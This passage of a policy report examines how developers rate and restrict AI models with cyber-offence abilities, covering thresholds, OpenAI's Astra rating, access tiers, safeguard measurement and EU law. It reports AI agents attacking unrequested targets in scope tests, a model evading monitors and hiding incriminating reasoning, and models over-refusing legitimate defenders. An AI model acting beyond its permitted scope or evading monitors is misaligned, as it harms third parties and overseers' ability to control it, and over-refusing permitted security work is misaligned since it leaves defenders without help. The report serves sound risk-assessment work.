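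Many of the companies that publish threat intelligence sell protection from the threats they describe. Anthropic, in its report on GTG-1002, also recommends AI for defence and says it wants Claude to help. These companies often have the only data, so their findings are still useful, but it is worth checking what their headline numbers include. For example, the seven incidents in Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) include both attacks that used AI and cases where AI systems escaped their developers' control. Government agencies have less to sell, though the FBI's wording on ConnectWise shows that they can also overstate a result.

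### Revising the hospital example

In the earlier calculation, the criminal group's agent needed two days of a person's time per intrusion and succeeded in 20% of attempts. Vapor Panda's known success rate was much lower, at least nine in about 200, or 4.5%. Unit 42's case suggests that an attempt can also take much less than two days. If the hospital's attackers spent half a day on each attempt and succeeded 4.5% of the time:

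- 2 × 250 ÷ 0.5 = 1,000 attempts, of which 45 succeed

The earlier estimate was 50 successes, so a much lower success rate would barely reduce the harm. The new numbers are still rough because spies and extortionists choose different targets and Vapor Panda may have had undiscovered victims.

The assessor should also reconsider how much the cost of running a model limits attackers. Amazon's decoy systems recorded a campaign in which thieves stole access keys for AI services and used them to cover the cost of searching for more keys. Such a group can make many more failed attempts than its own budget would allow.

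The time defenders have to react also matters. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. The hospital could avoid that delay by deciding in advance who may disconnect which systems, but only if somebody is there at night to see the alert.

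## Deciding whether a threshold is crossed and who gets access

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when tests, loss estimates and reports of real attacks conflict, as they often do. Most large developers compare the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of ability they defined in advance. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, limit who can use the model or withhold it.

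### The thresholds of six companies

The table condenses the cyber thresholds of six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which compiled them in January 2026.

| Company | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | One level | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |
| Anthropic | One level | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
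| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network that follows best practice, without human help |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud |
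| Microsoft | High | Give people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Microsoft | Critical | Give unskilled people meaningful help in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or let experts attack hardened targets in new ways |
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets |
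| OpenAI | Critical | Exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

OpenAI was still using its definition of Critical in September. Anthropic's row is less current, because the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and had revised it three more times by 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). In its notes on those three revisions, Anthropic mentions thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks.

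Developers base their thresholds on a model's abilities. They could instead use the computing power that went into training the model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. The Forum suggests using computing power only to decide which models need a closer look. A limit on expected deaths or losses would address the risk directly, but nobody can estimate these reliably, as the ransomware study showed. Abilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than computing power.

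Most of the thresholds involve either a model that lets people with little skill carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. An assessor needs a trial with human participants, like RAND's, to measure how much a model helps unskilled people, but can test autonomous attacks on a cyber range.

In the hospital example, a model saves a moderately skilled gang time inside a poorly defended network. Whether the model crosses a threshold depends on the threshold's wording. It wouldn't reach Amazon's threshold, because it finds no new vulnerabilities, or Meta's Cyber 1, because the hospital doesn't follow best practice. It might reach Microsoft's High level, if saving time counts as meaningful help, and OpenAI's High level, because it removes the gang's bottleneck. An assessor would have to estimate the total harm from all such attacks before applying Google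 DeepMind's threshold.

### What the thresholds leave open

The Forum admits that its members haven't defined words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". In RAND's trial, chatbots raised novices' completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points. None of the six definitions makes clear whether an increase of that size would be enough to cross a threshold.

There is also no agreed definition of "hardened". OpenAI describes targets as "reasonably hardened" in its High level and "hardened" in its Critical level, so a model's classification can depend on which term fits the target. AISI's Zero Energy range had automated protections but nobody responding to alarms, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about which term applies to it.

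Most thresholds also leave out highly skilled attackers, with Microsoft's Critical level the clearest exception. The Forum suggests that these attackers may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. This is a weak reason to leave them out, because state-sponsored groups were among the first to use agents in real intrusions, including the 2025 espionage campaign and the attack on ConnectWise's customers.

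The Forum also leaves open whether to add up small amounts of help given to many people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The NotPetya attack, which caused $10 billion in damage, falls far short of that. OpenAI says its safeguards also cover lesser harms, but a model that mainly causes a large number of ordinary crimes may not cross a threshold set for such extreme events.

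### From mixed evidence to a decision

No single test can show that a model has crossed one of these thresholds. The Forum therefore recommends judging all the evidence together, and suggests checking whether a model does any of five things much better than existing tools:

- planning an attack
- finding a new zero-day
- writing complex malicious software
- gaining higher privileges
- attacking a hardened target on its own

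It doesn't know which combination of results should be decisive.

The evidence may show that a model is over the line, show that it is under the line, or settle neither. In the unsettled case, a developer can treat the model as over the line because it can't show the opposite. Whether this is sensible depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that restricting a harmless model would cost society $1 billion in lost benefits, and releasing a dangerous one with ordinary safeguards would cost $10 billion. If there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected losses are:

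- Release it: 0.3 × $10 billion = $3 billion
- Restrict it: 0.7 × $1 billion = $0.7 billion

With these invented figures, restriction is the better choice when the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A developer that "cannot rule out" danger should say roughly how likely it thinks the danger is, because nobody can rule anything out completely and a 1% chance would not justify restriction here.

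Treating unsettled cases as dangerous also becomes less informative as models improve. When models solve nearly every test, a developer can't rule out that they have crossed the threshold, so they all get the same label. Anthropic reported a similar problem in February with its threshold for AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but said this was getting harder to show and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's risks anyway, so that less would depend on the classification.

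The company that built the model usually makes the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that an internal advisory group may review OpenAI's determinations and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Anthropic has a trust that helps choose its directors and, since April, can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Both arrangements add a check, but neither gives an outside body the final decision.

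### How OpenAI classified its models

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first of its models to get that rating, as a precaution and without finding that the model had reached that level. It had already announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would plan as though each new model could be High, citing the sharp rise in its models' capture-the-flag scores between August and November 2025. In July it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including the smallest and cheapest, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

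On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. It published the definition of Critical but no test scores. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and said it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

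Outsiders couldn't check this judgement. But the early announcement was probably better than a complete report a month later, because the Hugging Face breach had just shown that a model can do damage before its release.

Three days later, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber as High but not Critical. The published evidence was much fuller and makes the rating look less obvious. The model found over 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel that could give an intruder higher privileges, three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five flaws in a mobile operating system. It also found two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine. OpenAI says the model's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was too small for a Critical rating, but doesn't explain which part of the definition the model failed to meet. The reason may be that people guided some of this research, whereas the Critical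 level requires a model that can work without human guidance.

By 18 August, OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and the early results for Astra as the reasons, and says the company will revise its framework.

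On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. It published four main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench.
- On a new set of 20 recent V8 flaws, it gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days along the way.
- In a test led by experts, it combined unknown flaws in a hardened browser to run commands on the computer underneath.
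- It did the same in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

The perfect score is the weakest evidence, because OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers. The attacks on the browser and operating system are much stronger evidence, since nobody had published those flaws. But one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts helped. The published evidence therefore doesn't quite establish that Astra fits the definition, though it more than justifies caution. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range gives the rating some outside support.

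OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It based this partly on evidence that Astra stayed within its scope. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But in a later supply-chain simulation by AISI, Astra completed unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs, which suggests that the earlier test overstated how reliably it stays within scope.

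GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, also with a Critical rating. PCQuest reports that only selected, approved researchers could use it at first. OpenAI planned to admit all approved customers of its highest access tier over the following weeks, according to IBTimes Australia. This time OpenAI published exploitation scores, the Firefox and Linux findings and the results of its scope tests. Mozilla confirmed the Firefox count, but most of the other figures came only from OpenAI.

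Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. If both scores come from the same version of the test, GPT-6 Cyber is only moderately more skilled. The tighter limits on GPT-6 Cyber make sense mainly because it refuses far fewer requests.

### Who gets which model

OpenAI gives different users different versions of its models through a programme called Daybreak.

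| Access | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone | General-purpose models; filters and refusals block most advanced attack work |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General-purpose models without the cyber filters, though the models still refuse many requests |
| Daybreak Red | Approved people whose authorised work includes exploits or penetration testing | Specialised Cyber models that refuse far less |

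Astra didn't fit these tiers exactly when it was released. Ordinary users could have it review code for security problems but not write exploits. A small group of testers got its advanced abilities first, and Daybreak Blue customers were to get them later.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing and didn't plan a general release. By June its customers could use two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with safeguards. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US government then used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models, and how Anthropic switched them off for every customer to comply. The order reportedly followed a claim that someone had got around the safeguards.

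Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without any workaround. On 30 June, after researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", the government lifted the order with conditions, such as reporting malicious activity.

Restricting a model to selected partners prevents misuse even if its safeguards are poor, as long as the partners are trustworthy and nobody steals the model. But it also keeps the model from most defenders and from people whose work has nothing to do with security. A general release gives these people access but relies much more on the safeguards, which is why one reported failure was enough to shut down both models for weeks.

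The dispute was also hard to settle because there was no agreed way to measure how serious the failure was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4. A finding scores higher if it makes the model much more useful to attackers, applies to many kinds of attack, and is easy to discover and use. It scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time without extra expertise. An assessor estimating added risk needs to make the same comparison with a baseline. However, a scale designed by a developer and its partners still needs outside approval.

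### How to judge safeguards

An assessor needs to know how many harmful requests the safeguards stop, how much legitimate work they block, and how well the developer checks who is using the model. Any one of these results can be misleading on its own. For example, a model that refuses everything stops every harmful request but also blocks all legitimate work.

On OpenAI's set of attempts to talk a model into forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but people can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be:

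- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 0.59^10 = 99.5%
- Astra: 1 − 0.915^10 = 59%

The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI also uses filters and watches accounts for suspicious patterns, or higher, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. The report should therefore state how often a determined person succeeds over several days, with all safeguards working and the developer free to close the account.

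Even counting successes is difficult. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and had an AI model judge the results. The judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude as successes, but a person who read those answers found nothing in them that would help anyone do harm. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 60.9% and the person 45.8%. Only one person checked the answers, and automatic graders using a published scoring guide found a few harmful ones from Claude. But the graders also found a wide gap between the two models. An assessor should therefore ask whether people read the answers and what they counted as harmful.

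The effect on legitimate work depends heavily on how rare attackers are. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter stops 95% of those but also blocks 2% of the rest:

- Harmful requests blocked: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- Legitimate requests blocked: 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980

About 95% of the blocked requests are legitimate, even though the filter seems accurate. Security workers are affected most, because their requests look like an attacker's. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could also interrupt work with no obvious connection to security, especially during long agent runs.

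OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes avoid the company's monitors when testers told it to, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra breaks rules more often in general, but an assessor shouldn't count this monitoring as a fully independent safeguard.

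Identity checks help only if they are hard to pass. OpenAI says it verifies Daybreak customers' identities, restricts the permitted uses and makes customers sign legal statements. Since September it has also required individuals to log in with a hardware key, which makes stolen accounts less useful. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, who runs the technology side of a robotics company and studies security as a hobby, says he only had to upload a photo of his driving licence to join Daybreak Blue. A licence doesn't show what its holder intends to do. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the customer is authorised to do, and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks.

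Nobody has settled how good safeguards must be before a developer may release a Critical model. A critic writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework sets no required level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% but no minimum acceptable rate to compare it with.

### What defenders complain about

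Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have found that the leading developers' models often refuse to help them. OpenAI partly accepts this criticism. It built GPT-5.5 Cyber for security researchers, but they complained of persistent refusals, and the model completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's advanced test requests. Its successor completed 95%.

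Justicz found a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu in two hours with GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue. He says OpenAI later seemed to have made that tier worse at finding vulnerabilities. He spent about $5,000 of his own money finding several exploits. Easy access let him, a hobbyist, help protect a widely used system, but a criminal with a driving licence might have got access just as easily.

Defenders also told Fernholz that they are restricted while attackers use open-weight models without safeguards. This complaint is strongest for defenders who must write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and weaker for organisations that mainly need to install existing fixes.

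Access is also uneven. OpenAI says "thousands" of professionals take part in Daybreak, and early users of GPT-6 Cyber include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. The hospital with four IT staff would struggle to use such a model even if OpenAI gave it access. A $1 billion programme is meant to help government agencies and essential services with limited resources, but money for model use won't by itself give a hospital the staff to check findings and install fixes.

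### Whether restricting one model achieves much

AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If so, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. Anyone could then use it without identity checks or filters.

Other closed models caught up even faster. AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, similar to Mythos Preview's 68.6%. Riegler and colleagues conclude that this level of ability had already spread, so restricting one model may delay particular attacks but does much less to keep the ability out of reach. But GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so for an attacker who can't get around them, the time open-weight models take to catch up matters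 more than the 23 days.

The lag also varies by task. In the study by Heldt and colleagues, GLM-5.3 almost matched Claude Opus 5 at attacking flaws that were mostly unpublished. On ExploitGym, the older GLM-5.1 succeeded on only four targets, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. Some attackers don't need the best model. Those who used ARTEX often chose cheap Chinese models, so restricting Mythos Preview would have made little difference to them.

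Riegler and colleagues argue that governments should look at the whole system, because a model that is harmless in one harness can be dangerous in another. They cite research in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of a general set of computer tasks, depending on the harness. A developer's own tests therefore show the least that a model can do, since somebody else may build a better harness. Riegler and colleagues want the duty to assess a system to fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do.

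They don't reject restrictions, and they admit that uncertainty about what others could get a model to do is the best argument for limiting access to it. Their proposed duty would apply to people who publish or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators and buyers, because criminals would ignore it. The duty would make assessments more accurate but wouldn't replace limits on access.

The main reply to the objection is that even a short delay gives defenders time to install fixes. Suppose a partner with early access finds a flaw on the first day, the maintainers need 90 days to publish a fix, and a typical organisation needs another 43 days to install it, so the organisation is safe after 133 days. A seven-month delay (about 210 days) would leave it 77 days to spare, but a four-month delay (about 120 days) would end 13 days before it was safe.

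The delay helps only if people use it to fix software. Mozilla fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, and most users got the fixes automatically. But almost seven months after the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's public ledger showed fixes for only about 4% of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers. Even allowing for unrecorded fixes and late reports, most of the delay has passed without repairs to much of this software. The delay does not help equipment that no longer gets fixes.

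An assessor who recommends restricting access should state how long the restriction is likely to work, who will use that time to fix vulnerabilities and what they will have fixed by the end. Developers of an open-weight model have to answer these questions before release, because they can't withdraw the model afterwards.

### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's code of practice names cyber offence as one of these risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability. The EU has postponed some of the Act's other duties, for "high-risk" systems, to December 2027 and August 2028.

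These rules let regulators restrict a model, which makes them stronger than the companies' own thresholds, which a company can rewrite. But regulators, like the companies, find it hard to decide how much ability is too much. Riegler and colleagues point out that enforcement has begun even though there is no agreed way to measure offensive ability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the Act covers. It explains that the company will also keep using its separate Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal limits for computing power. It helps to check which document a published rating refers to, because a rating of High or Critical doesn't by itself show that a model meets the legal requirements.

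The rules also fit poorly when one company builds the model and another party builds the harness. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses none. Other parts of EU law might cover someone who sells a finished product, but Riegler and colleagues doubt that they clearly cover someone who builds a harness and never puts it on the market.
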